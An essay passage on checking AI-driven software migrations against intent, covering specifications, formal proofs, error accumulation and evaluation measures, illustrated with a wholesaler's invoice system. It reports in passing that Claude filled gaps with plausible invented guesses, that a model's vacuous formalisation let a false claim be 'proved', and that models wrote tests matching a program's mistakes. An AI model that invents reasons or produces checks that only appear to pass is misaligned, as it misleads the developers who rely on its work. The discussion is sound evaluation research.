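Interviews could fill some of the gaps while the people who know the reasons are still at the company. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent questioned simulated employees to reconstruct the description of a data table, and recovered 94.9 per cent of it. It often succeeded without reaching the person who had supplied the information, because colleagues had passed parts of it on. But in the simulation, the knowledge always existed somewhere in the company. Real employees forget, misremember and retire, and the paper reports only preliminary results with real staff.

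This kind of search takes little work, and the wholesaler would do well to have it done before the port. It might turn up the 2009 printer crash or the expired contract. If it finds nothing about the plug, the agent should say so. Claude filled gaps with plausible guesses even when it had the Python code to check. An invented reason would be worse than none, because the next programmer would have no cause to question it. If the search finds no reason, someone at the wholesaler has to decide what a plug should cost and write down why.

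## Writing intent as a specification that can be checked

Once the wholesaler has decided what a plug should cost, it can record the decision as a sentence in a document or as a rule that a computer checks. The sentence helps if the next programmer reads it, but the rule will catch an agent that charges £18 instead of £20 even if everyone has forgotten the decision.

Lahiri argues that software now needs rules of this kind more than it needs more code. Models write code faster than people can review it, and the code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Tools that check programs against specifications have existed for decades, but somebody has to supply the specification. He therefore wants models to turn people's vague requests into statements that a computer can check, a process he calls intent formalization.

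Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a typical model's code keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. But the user may have wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri separates the two readings with a pair of checks written in code. One requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list, and the other requires every number that occurs once in the original to be in the result. Together they rule out [1, 2, 3, 4] but still allow [4, 3, 1, 1], which contains a duplicate. Lahiri wrote the checks only to tell the two readings apart, which they do, but it is easy to leave out a requirement.

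### From tests to proofs

Lahiri arranges specifications by how much of a program's behaviour they cover. Here are three kinds, applied to a function that sorts a list:

| Kind | Example | Inputs covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Given [3, 1, 2], the function returns [1, 2, 3] | Only those listed | Somebody has to supply each right answer |
| Runtime contract | After every call, the program checks that the result is in order | Every input the program meets in use | The checks take time and reveal a fault only when it occurs |
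| Logical contract | For every possible list, the result is in order | All | It needs a specialised language and a proof |

Tests and runtime contracts work in any ordinary programming language, so the wholesaler could add them to its invoice program now. They also help with specifications meant to be proved, because a contract that fails a simple test isn't worth trying to prove.

Domain-specific languages are at the far end of Lahiri's range, where a specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. In a system called 3DGen, models turned the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 data formats, and a verified tool produced C or Rust code from those descriptions. Generating code from the specification keeps the two consistent, but somebody first has to design a language for that kind of program.

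### A specification for sorting

Sorting is harder to specify than it looks. If the specification only requires the result to be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

To fix this, the specification should require each item to occur the same number of times in the result as in the input, which excludes the empty list. Requiring only "the same items" is too vague, because it could mean just that every item in one list also occurs in the other. A function could then turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2].

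The improved version still doesn't specify the order of equal items. If the wholesaler sorts its invoices by date, and invoices 101 and 102 have the same date, either may come first. The old program may always have put 101 first, and a customer may rely on that. The improved version doesn't limit running time either. A function could satisfy it by trying every possible ordering of the list until it found one that was in order. Twenty items have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, so trying a billion per second could take 77 years.

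Experts also miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every item in the result to be in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The corrected specification requires an item to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

### Scoring a specification

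A specification can fail by rejecting a correct program or by accepting a wrong one. Lahiri calls it sound if it accepts correct programs, and complete if it rejects wrong ones. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) puts the relation in terms of sets. If U is the set of programs the user would accept, and ⟦s⟧ is the set that meets specification s, a good specification should have

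⟦s⟧ ⊇ U

so that it rejects nothing the user would accept. This is soundness. A specification that accepts every program has it too, which is why completeness also matters.

Nobody can list U, because it exists only in the user's head. Lahiri's practical substitute is a set of tests with known right answers. A specification is sound on those tests if it accepts every right answer. To measure completeness, a program changes the right answers into wrong ones and counts the share that the specification rejects. For the input [3, 1, 2], with four wrong outputs, the count might go like this:

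| Wrong output | "In order" | "In order, with the same items" |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 2, 4] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 1, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| Completeness | 25% | 100% |

The 100 per cent score depends on which wrong outputs somebody chose. None of these has equal items in the wrong order or is 77 years late. Lahiri therefore wants the wrong outputs to resemble actual mistakes by people and models. For the wholesaler's two-line invoice, the rule "VAT is more than zero and less than the price" would score perfectly against wrong outputs of £0 and £400, because it rejects both, even though it would also accept £4.24.

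Automatic scoring can still catch errors that people miss. Lahiri applied it to specifications that people had already labelled and found three wrong labels and two specifications with copying errors.

### Specifications that models write

Models can write useful specifications from English descriptions. In an experiment that Lahiri summarises, they wrote postconditions, which are checks on a function's result, for Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught one bug in eight. Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's behaviour as it runs, had missed some of these bugs. Its rules can reflect only what the program already does, whereas a description may include what somebody wanted it to do. One in eight isn't many, but the best model tested was GPT-4, which is now very old.

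Evidence from 2026 suggests that models are now much better at writing specifications that a computer will accept than at writing correct ones. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several studies. In one, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. In another, some of the specifications that models wrote for Rust programs omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but the figures come from other researchers.

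A proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong. In one example, researchers gave a model a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's formal version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement covers no cases, and in logic a statement about no cases is true. A proof checker would therefore accept a proof of it. A claim about every invoice with fewer than zero lines would be just as easy to prove, because no such invoice exists.

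In another of their examples, a team asked Claude to describe how etcd, a database, implements Raft, a published method for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. This matters for migration, where people often need to preserve the differences between a real program and the textbook version.

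A specification need not be correct to help find bugs. When code breaks a rule that a model proposed, a person can decide whether the code or the rule is wrong. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer rules that code should follow and test them on many generated inputs. The agent found bugs in the widely used Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, though the team needed extensive manual checking to confirm them. In Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026), agents chose what to specify, wrote the specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems about three projects with almost no human work. They also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

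Writing rules formally may not be the best way to find every such bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as a conflict with the implicit rules for how a program should work. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

### Asking about an example

Since only the user knows what the user meant, somebody has to ask. Most users can't read a logical contract, but they can judge an example. A system called TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, uses this fact:

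1. A model writes several programs for the same request.
2. The system looks for an input on which the programs disagree and turns it into a test.
3. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
4. The system discards the programs that contradict the answer.

For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", one test gave [2, 2] as the expected result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. The user rejected the test, which established that the result should contain each shared number once. The system then dropped every program that kept repeats.

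In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. They were right 40 per cent of the time without TiCoder and 84 per cent with it, and they reported less mental effort when using it. The effect is large given that the developers only had to answer a few questions, but the group was small and the tasks were short benchmark problems.

TiCoder can ask only about differences among the programs that the model wrote. If they all round VAT to the nearest penny on each line, TiCoder will never ask the wholesaler about the other method that HMRC allows. Writing many versions of a whole system to compare them would also be expensive, as Lahiri acknowledges.

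### Requests that leave things out

A larger experiment, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when agents can question a client before building a whole program. Its 100 tasks are made from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and some files, and may ask any number of questions. Another model plays the client and answers from the full requirements, and a supervising model checks each reply. The agent then builds the program without further help, and succeeds only if the program passes every acceptance test.

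The researchers also ran two of the models on the same tasks with no questions allowed, and again with all the requirements supplied at the start. The table gives the share of tasks on which the models succeeded.

| Model | No questions | After asking | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Most of the failures in the first column came from missing facts. When GPT-5.6 Luna had all the requirements, its failures fell from 94 to 25. Asking questions achieved about three-fifths of the improvement that full requirements gave for GPT-5.6 Luna, and half for GLM-5.3 Flash, so the agents either didn't ask about everything they needed or didn't use all the answers. Missing facts don't explain the remaining 25 failures, because the model had been told what to build.

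The scores in the first column probably exaggerate how badly an agent guesses. The tests call each program in a fixed way, and an agent may have to ask the client what that is. Without the answer, an agent can write a good program that fails every test, as happened with some of the programs that models rebuilt from COBOL.

Among the nine models that could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 67 per cent. It had helped the researchers write the tasks and tests, which may have given it some advantage. A task has about five requirements, and a model that independently met each with probability 0.92 would score about the same, so the result doesn't show any special difficulty with whole programs.

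Li and colleagues also had each agent answer questions about what the client wanted, in a separate run so that the questions couldn't give anything away to the agent writing the code. The agents still gave wrong answers about 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the requirements that clients had fully explained. For 6 to 8 per cent of all requirements, the agent described the requirement correctly but its program failed the tests for it. An agent can therefore fail to get an answer, misunderstand it or fail to act on it, though agents turned most of the requirements they understood into working code.

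The instructions told the agents to clarify critical details, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they would have noticed a gap unprompted. An unprompted agent may well behave worse than one in SWE-Clar, judging by Claude's seven guesses in the port of Anthropic's Messages API. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents know when to seek help. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) scores the recovery of implicit requirements separately from the finished code, so readers can see whether a failure began with a missing fact.

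### What a proof adds

For a formal proof, a person or a model writes the specification and the proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing these proofs an ideal job for a language model, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

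Until recently, formal verification took too much work for nearly all software. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI models have greatly reduced this work. Lean (2026) describes how the researcher Ilya Sergey, working with Claude, verified a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs, in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

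In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which look for crashes. The team automatically converted these tests into specifications covering every input of up to 64 MB (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overrun a block of memory.

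EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The specifications took almost no effort to write, because nobody had to ask users whether they wanted this. But a library that ignored its input and exited at once would have the same property, and so could an invoice program that wrongly charged £4.24.

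Richer properties can be proved where people have already written down what they want. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for its format. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof that the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the messaging app, hold down to the machine instructions. Cryptographers have spent years defining such protections, whereas the wholesaler has only a letter in a filing cabinet.

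### What a proof leaves open

Google DeepMind's Signal verification covered a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles is optimistic about proofs but points out that bug reports are far easier to understand than the definitions on which a proof depends.

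Those definitions may not describe the real program. If an AI model translates TypeScript into Lean for the proof, it may drop an error path, and the proof will then cover a different program from the one that runs. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by working on compiled code, although they still had to assume that their models of the processor and Linux were accurate. Another remedy is to prove that the simplified version matches the real code. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a blockchain team first proved that a simplified model of its balance checks was safe and later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model.

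*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports two faults found by fuzzing a separate version of zlib that had been verified in Lean. According to a passage quoted on jmason.ie (2026), one fault let an attacker stop the program from working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every proof had assumed to be correct. The verified code was otherwise very hard to break, so the proofs had achieved a lot, and neither fault contradicted them.

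### Is the specification any easier than the program?

Writing a complete specification may be as hard as writing the program. For the wholesaler's VAT calculation, it would have to give the rate, when to round, how to treat half-pennies and the method agreed with HMRC. It would be about as long as the code and could contain the same mistakes.

A commenter on hn.nuxt.dev goes further, arguing that for much software, nobody can know what it should do before trying it. The commenter allows for exceptions such as Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX, which could draw on 500 years of book printing. The conversations behind SWE-Clar fit this view to some extent. Of the requirements missing from clients' first requests, on average about 31 per cent came up after the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients may have changed their minds after seeing the work, but others may just have forgotten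 to mention a requirement earlier.

Kleppmann replies that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. That is true, but the objection compares the specification with the program, and how those two compare depends on the program. Two short rules specify most of what people want from sorting, while a fast sorting function is long and easy to get wrong. What people want from databases and compression is also simple, and the hard part is doing it quickly. Keles compares these parts of software to a car's engine and the user interface to its seat, for which there are preferences and guidelines but no formula. VAT falls in between because its rules are exact but have about as many cases as the code.

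A partial specification can also be worth writing. The single sentence "Every customer record that leaves the service has an entry in the log" would catch the faulty cache whichever of the 40 endpoints contained it. Lahiri favours starting with the points where a request is most ambiguous and specifying more only where a failure would be serious.

Even a specification as long as the program can expose mistakes, because an error goes undetected only if it appears in both. This works best if different people write the two from different sources. If one model writes both from the same misunderstanding, they will match and the error will go undetected. A person therefore has to read the specification, which is feasible only if it is much shorter than the code.

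Intent is easier to specify in a migration because the old program already defines an output for every input. The people in charge need to write down only where the new program should differ, such as "a plug with no record costs £20" or "no C remains in the build". The next step is to combine the description of a change with everything that should stay the same, which Lahiri lists as an unsolved research problem.

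## What an evaluation would have to measure

If a model gets each of 1,000 functions right with probability 0.999, independently of the rest, it will port the whole system correctly in about 37 per cent of attempts. Any test of the strong claim, that models are specifically worse at whole programs than at the parts, must first rule out this accumulation of small mistakes as the explanation.

### How small mistakes add up

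If function *i* is right with probability pᵢ, and mistakes are independent, then

P(every function right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same idea to calculate how long a task a model can complete. A model with accuracy p at every step can complete ln s / ln p steps with probability s. For a 50 per cent chance of success, that is 69 steps for a model that is 99 per cent accurate and 693 for one that is 99.9 per cent accurate. A benchmark of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point between them.

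The average accuracy isn't enough to apply the formula, though. Here are three ways to get 99.9 per cent of 1,000 functions right:

| How the mistakes fall | Whole system right |
|---|---|
| Every function has the same small chance of a mistake | 37% |
| One function is wrong in every port, and the rest never are | 0% |
| One port in ten has ten wrong functions, and the rest have none | 90% |

In the second row, the model might always mistranslate the function that handles leap years. In the third, it might occasionally misread a shared rule and then break every function that depends on it. A single port can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluation needs repeated ports of the same system and a separate success rate for each function.

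Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that comparing success rates on short and long tasks can't establish how an agent's chance of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a constant chance of failure per minute of human work as a baseline, and later concluded that the chance falls as a task goes on. But tasks also differ in difficulty, and the ones an agent is still getting right after an hour's worth of work are mostly the easy ones. The failure rate can therefore seem to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task.

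Repeated runs give more information because they show how often an agent succeeds twice at the same task. In one release of METR's data, the repeated runs were evidence against a falling failure rate for all five leading models. In another, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao concludes that experiments on the same task at several lengths are needed to settle whether the failure rate falls.

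Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had the model add that word's number to a running total. The larger models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. When the researchers edited the earlier answers to include more mistakes, the models made more mistakes afterwards.

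So these models got worse as the job went on, which accumulation can't explain. Earlier mistakes had no such effect on models that reason before answering, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go. Adding numbers is very different from porting software, but the experiment shows that comparison with a baseline can expose a real weakness, which a newer kind of model may not have.

### The same functions, alone and in a system

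A paired test for software could use a system of 40 functions for which a correct port already exists.

In the isolated condition, the model translates each function in a separate session. It gets a written contract that specifies the names, the types and what other functions expect. Without the contract, it would have to guess these details, as models did when Chand and colleagues gave them one file at a time. The researchers swap each translated function into the correct port and run its tests.

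In the system condition, the same model ports all 40 functions in one job, with the same contracts, tools and total budget. The researchers test each of its functions in the correct port as before, then test the complete system the model built.

Suppose the model gets each function right 99 per cent of the time in isolation. These invented results are for 100 ports:

| | Ports |
|---|---|
| Every function right, as predicted from the isolated results (0.99⁴⁰) | 67 |
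| Every function right, as observed | 55 |
| Whole system right, as observed | 40 |

Sixty ports failed, and accumulation accounts for 33 of them. Another 12 failed because the model translated the functions less accurately within the large job than in isolation. In the remaining 15, every function passed its tests but the system didn't work. Only the 27 failures in these last two groups support the strong claim.

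The 15 also need a closer look, because a function can contain a mistake that its tests miss. The researchers could replace the functions one at a time with correct versions. If one replacement repairs the system, the mistake was in that function. If none does, the problem is probably in something that connects the functions, such as shared data or startup order. With only 100 ports, each count could be off by about ten in either direction by chance, so a serious test would need several hundred.

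The baseline assumes that nobody notices and repairs a mistake, so agents should be able to run and correct their code in both conditions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest recording what an agent could have noticed. They had Claude read 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The original mistake came at a median of 18 per cent of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something contradicted the mistake before the end, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample didn't include successful runs, so the study can't show how often agents recover. But an evaluation should count agents that ignore an error message separately from those that never get one, because these are different problems.

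### Tests passed and requests matched

The paired test is a way to study models. A company that wants to know whether a particular port is good enough needs other measures, and the usual one is simple:

pass rate = tests passed ÷ tests run

This counts every test equally, however many people use the feature it covers. Agreement weighted by real use corrects that:

agreement = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

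Here w is the share of real requests that are of a given kind, and a is the share of those requests on which the old and new versions match. The weights w add up to 1.

Suppose the wholesaler has 50 tests and the new version fails one, for a pass rate of 98 per cent. If that test covers the customer's address, and 75 per cent of requests include an address, the old and new versions disagree on all of those requests and agreement is only 25 per cent. Anthropic's Messages API port had almost exactly these scores at one point. Agreement can also be higher than the pass rate. If the new version fails ten tests, but the features they cover appear in one request in 1,000, the pass rate is 80 per cent and agreement is 99.9 per cent.

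A low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean many mistakes, because one bug can stop a whole translation from working, as a syntax error did in charcoal-cli. RepoMod-Bench (Li et al.) calls this "single-point collapse".

Agreement measures how often differences occur, not how much harm they do. The wholesaler's VAT return might be one request in a million. The company could weight requests by the money involved, or list the kinds of request where any difference blocks the release.

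Even perfect agreement on a sample leaves some doubt. If the true rate of mismatches is r, the chance of seeing none in n random requests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 6,000 requests produce no mismatch, the upper limit on the mismatch rate is about 0.05 per cent. A company that sends 100,000 invoices a day could still get 50 wrong every day.

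The formula also shows how little a few examples can prove. According to Anthropic, Mike Krieger used Claude to port a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, then compared the two versions on seven real-world scenarios. If those had been a random sample, seven matches would have ruled out only mismatch rates above 35 per cent. Krieger chose the scenarios deliberately, which probably made them more informative. Claude then wrote its own tests and ran them for four nights, exposing further small faults that the scenarios had missed.

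The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Six thousand orders from one customer reveal little about the other customers, and 6,000 inputs from a random generator reveal little about what customers send.

### Planting faults to test the tests

To find out whether a test suite would notice a mistake, programmers can add some deliberately. They change one line of a working program, run the tests and see whether any fail. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines the resulting mutation score in a way that amounts to

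score = faults caught ÷ (faults planted − faults that have no effect)

The subtraction matters because some changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so no test could catch them. For example, if a quantity is never zero, changing "more than 0" to "0 or more" has no effect. The same work defines a fault's difficulty as the share of tests that don't trigger it, so a fault that one test in 50 triggers has a difficulty of 0.98.

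For a migration, the planted faults should include ones that cross several parts of the system, such as one endpoint that doesn't write to the log or a program that adds before it rounds. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) shows a model the existing tests and asks it for a fault that none of them catches. A larger set of tests then confirms that the fault is real. These faults can't be used to score the existing tests, which miss every one by design, but each fault points to a missing test.

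A test suite should also accept correct programs. For every task in SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues wrote a second correct program, implemented differently, and another that breaks one chosen requirement. The tests had to accept the correct program and reject the faulty one. A team that checks only for missed faults could end up with a suite that rejects good ports over unimportant differences.

Planted faults don't reveal whether the tests expect the right answers. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often wrote expected answers that matched what a program did rather than what it should have done. Such answers are fine for checking that a port preserves behaviour. But a test that expects a mistaken £4.24 will catch every planted fault in the VAT calculation and still fail when someone corrects the mistake.

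### Holding requirements back

An evaluation can measure whether an agent finds what nobody told it, but only if the researchers know what they left out. They start with a full list of requirements, remove some from the request, and leave each one where the agent could find it, such as in the old code, in a document or with a person who answers questions. Then

recall = withheld requirements that the finished system meets ÷ all withheld requirements

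As in SWE-Clar, the same model should also do the job with only the request, and again with the full list. The researchers should record how many questions the agent asks, since it could get high recall by asking a busy accountant about everything.

An evaluation would have to score whether an agent finds a requirement separately from whether its program meets it. Depending on the model, programs in SWE-Clar passed the tests for 86 to 91 per cent of the requirements that agents had explained correctly, but only 34 to 68 per cent of those they had explained wrongly. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which also varies how much of the requirements an agent is given, found that GPT-5.5 recovered more requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower overall.

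Recall is a fair measure only if the agent had some way to find the answer. *BackendForge* (2026) used an AI reviewer to compare candidate tests with the specification that agents could see. The reviewer removed 113 tests, most often because they read too much into the task or demanded something that the specification didn't support. *TestJack* (2026) separates requirements that the request states, those that a reader could infer and those that are truly ambiguous. It warns that the last group can include clear requirements that agents usually skip because they earn no credit in tests or because the agents' instructions favour small changes.

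The wholesaler's request includes "show the VAT on the invoice", and any reader could infer that VAT on a sale isn't negative. The rounding method is ambiguous unless the agent can see the letter from HMRC or ask somebody who has read it.

### Auditing the purpose and searching for differences

Neither tests nor traffic can show that a migration has achieved its purpose, so SWE Refactor Bench begins with an audit. A company can write its own audit questions, preferably before the port starts, because afterwards it may be tempted to choose questions that the port will pass. It should then test the questions on the old program, which must fail, and on a small port that everyone agrees is good, which must pass.

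If an AI model answers the questions, it should answer each one more than once. Hong and colleagues collected three verdicts on each question, which agreed 96.3 per cent of the time. But 35 of the 340 submissions that passed the audit had at least one two-to-one vote, so 305 would have passed if a single vote against had been enough to fail a submission.

An adversarial search, like the last stage of SWE Refactor Bench, covers cases that nobody thought to include in the tests or the audit. In one of Hong and colleagues' cases, which few people would think to test for, only the new version of SQLite left a temporary file behind after a change of settings.

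A search that finds nothing gives no error rate, because the searchers don't choose inputs at random. The team can still estimate how good the search is by planting ten differences and counting how many the agents find.

Using several copies of one model adds less than it seems to. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a card game in which players have to work out what their teammates know. Some teammates were harder to read than others, and that alone made three copies of a model err together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A group of four different Claude models made fewer joint errors than copies of the strongest one (7.5 per cent against 9.0). The gain is modest and comes from a card game, but mixing models adds little expense.

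### Making later changes to the result

A port can behave perfectly and still be hard to change. *SWE-CI* (2026) treats maintainability as whether later modifications work, and an evaluation can measure this by having an agent modify the port. When a modification fails, it is difficult to tell whether the port was badly written or the task itself was hard.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, solve this by having an agent do each task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects, and the agent makes the second and third changes both ways. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. The table gives the share of changes after which the new tests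 and all the earlier ones passed.

| The agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Starting from developers' code | Starting from its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The agents did much worse overall when they started from their own code than from the developers' code, but not when their own code passed the earlier tests. Part of the gap is automatic, since an old failure counts against the new change unless the agent repairs it. But inherited failures also interfered with the new work. Judged only on the new task, the agents' success rate was 7.6 points lower when they started from code with inherited failures than when they started from the developers' code. The agents couldn't see the tests, so they usually didn't know there was anything to repair.

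Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of some functions from existing projects, had agents fill them in again, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then worked on a further issue, starting from either the agent-written version or the original. They usually did worse on the agent-written version, by up to 13.1 points, though in a few combinations they did as well or better. The clearest warning signs were small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors.

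The two studies disagree about agent-written code that passes its tests. Patel and colleagues used older models, and half of the projects in SWE-Maintain have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, so the difference could come from the models or the projects. The tests in Patel's projects may also have left more behaviour unchecked, which could explain it too. Until somebody repeats both designs with the same models, passing the old tests looks necessary for a good starting point but may not be sufficient.

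Agents seem to do worse over longer sequences of changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build a program from scratch and extend it in three to eight stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, then adds other languages and more complex searches. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 per cent of the stages, or 28.1 per cent excluding tests from earlier stages. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. Telling agents to write cleaner code gave them a better start but didn't slow the decline. The benchmark doesn't supply a developer-written version of the program to start from at each stage, so it can't show how much of the decline and rising cost came from the agents' earlier code and how much from harder tasks.

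For a migration, the natural comparison is to make the same change to the old system and the new one. The company would learn whether its software has become harder to change, but not why, because the agent making the change may be better at one of the two languages. Comparing two ports written in the same language would remove that problem.

### A scoring sheet for the invoice system

Suppose the wholesaler has ported its invoice system so that it can switch off an old server. Before the real port, it ran a trial on a copy of the system, withholding ten requirements from the agent. It then gave the agent everything it had learned, except one rule that the trial had missed and nobody followed up. All the figures are invented.

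| Measure | Result | Fault that only this measure exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Test pass rate | 499 of 500 | The yearly statement of account leaves out December |
| Agreement on real requests | 5,280 of 6,000 (88%) | One large customer sends product codes in lower case, and the new program rejects them |
| Planted faults | 34 of 40 caught | The tests for credit notes accept any VAT above zero |
| Withheld requirements | 9 of 10 met | Both versions charge £4.24 by a method that HMRC never agreed to |
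| Purpose audit | 5 of 6 questions passed | The new program sends credit notes to the old server for processing |
| Adversarial search | One difference in six hours | A payment period that starts on 29 February ends a day early |
| Later change, 20 attempts each | 17 from the old code, 11 from the new | Nine files have their own copy of the VAT rounding |

The sampled week included no yearly statements, and the searchers had instructions to skip anything a test already covered. They also had no customer data, so they didn't think to try lower-case codes. The credit-note fault is in the tests and not in the port, so no other check would reveal it until a real mistake got through. Comparing the two versions can't expose the £4.24 charge, because both make it. It also can't reveal that the old server is still doing some of the work, because the results still match. The copied rounding code gives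 the right answers today, but an agent that adds a shop till may change eight copies and miss one.

A longer search might well have found some of the other faults, so in practice the measures would overlap more than this. The table still shows why the wholesaler shouldn't average the scores. Most of them are high, but the project failed at its only purpose, because the old server has to stay on. A failed audit should be enough to block the release, and so should a VAT error. The later-change result is weaker evidence, because a gap of 17 to 11 in 20 attempts could be chance.

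After fixing the product codes, the team needs a new sample of requests, because the agent has already seen the old ones. Matching results on those requests would show only that the fix works for them.

### Objections

Scoring software against intent requires people to agree on what they want, and often they don't. The sales department may want to keep the £18 plug while the accountants want £20. Averaging the two would produce a requirement that neither wants. It is better to have each department judge the requirements separately, ask whoever is in charge to settle the disputes, and report anything still unsettled without scoring it. Disagreement also limits how high a score can go, since METR found that even patches a project has already merged don't all satisfy its maintainers. Lu and colleagues concede that grading by written criteria is subjective. But they report that, after calibration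 and manual review of every task, their rate of wrongly accepted solutions was 81 per cent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, so careful preparation can help a great deal.

AI judges make mistakes, but a team can measure the mistakes and correct for them. In Hong and colleagues' comparison with human reviewers, the judge passed 75 of the 89 submissions that people considered real migrations (84.3 per cent) and 2 of the 67 that they didn't (3.0 per cent). It passed 65.4 per cent of all 520 runs. If its error rates were the same throughout, the share that people would have accepted is

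(65.4 − 3.0) ÷ (84.3 − 3.0) ≈ 77 per cent

The human reviewers looked at only 6 of the 20 projects, so this is a rough estimate. The judge was also one of the models being compared. It passed 57.1 per cent of the submissions from its own model family and 72.5 per cent of the others. These rates show no sign of favouritism, but they could hide some if its own family's submissions were much worse.

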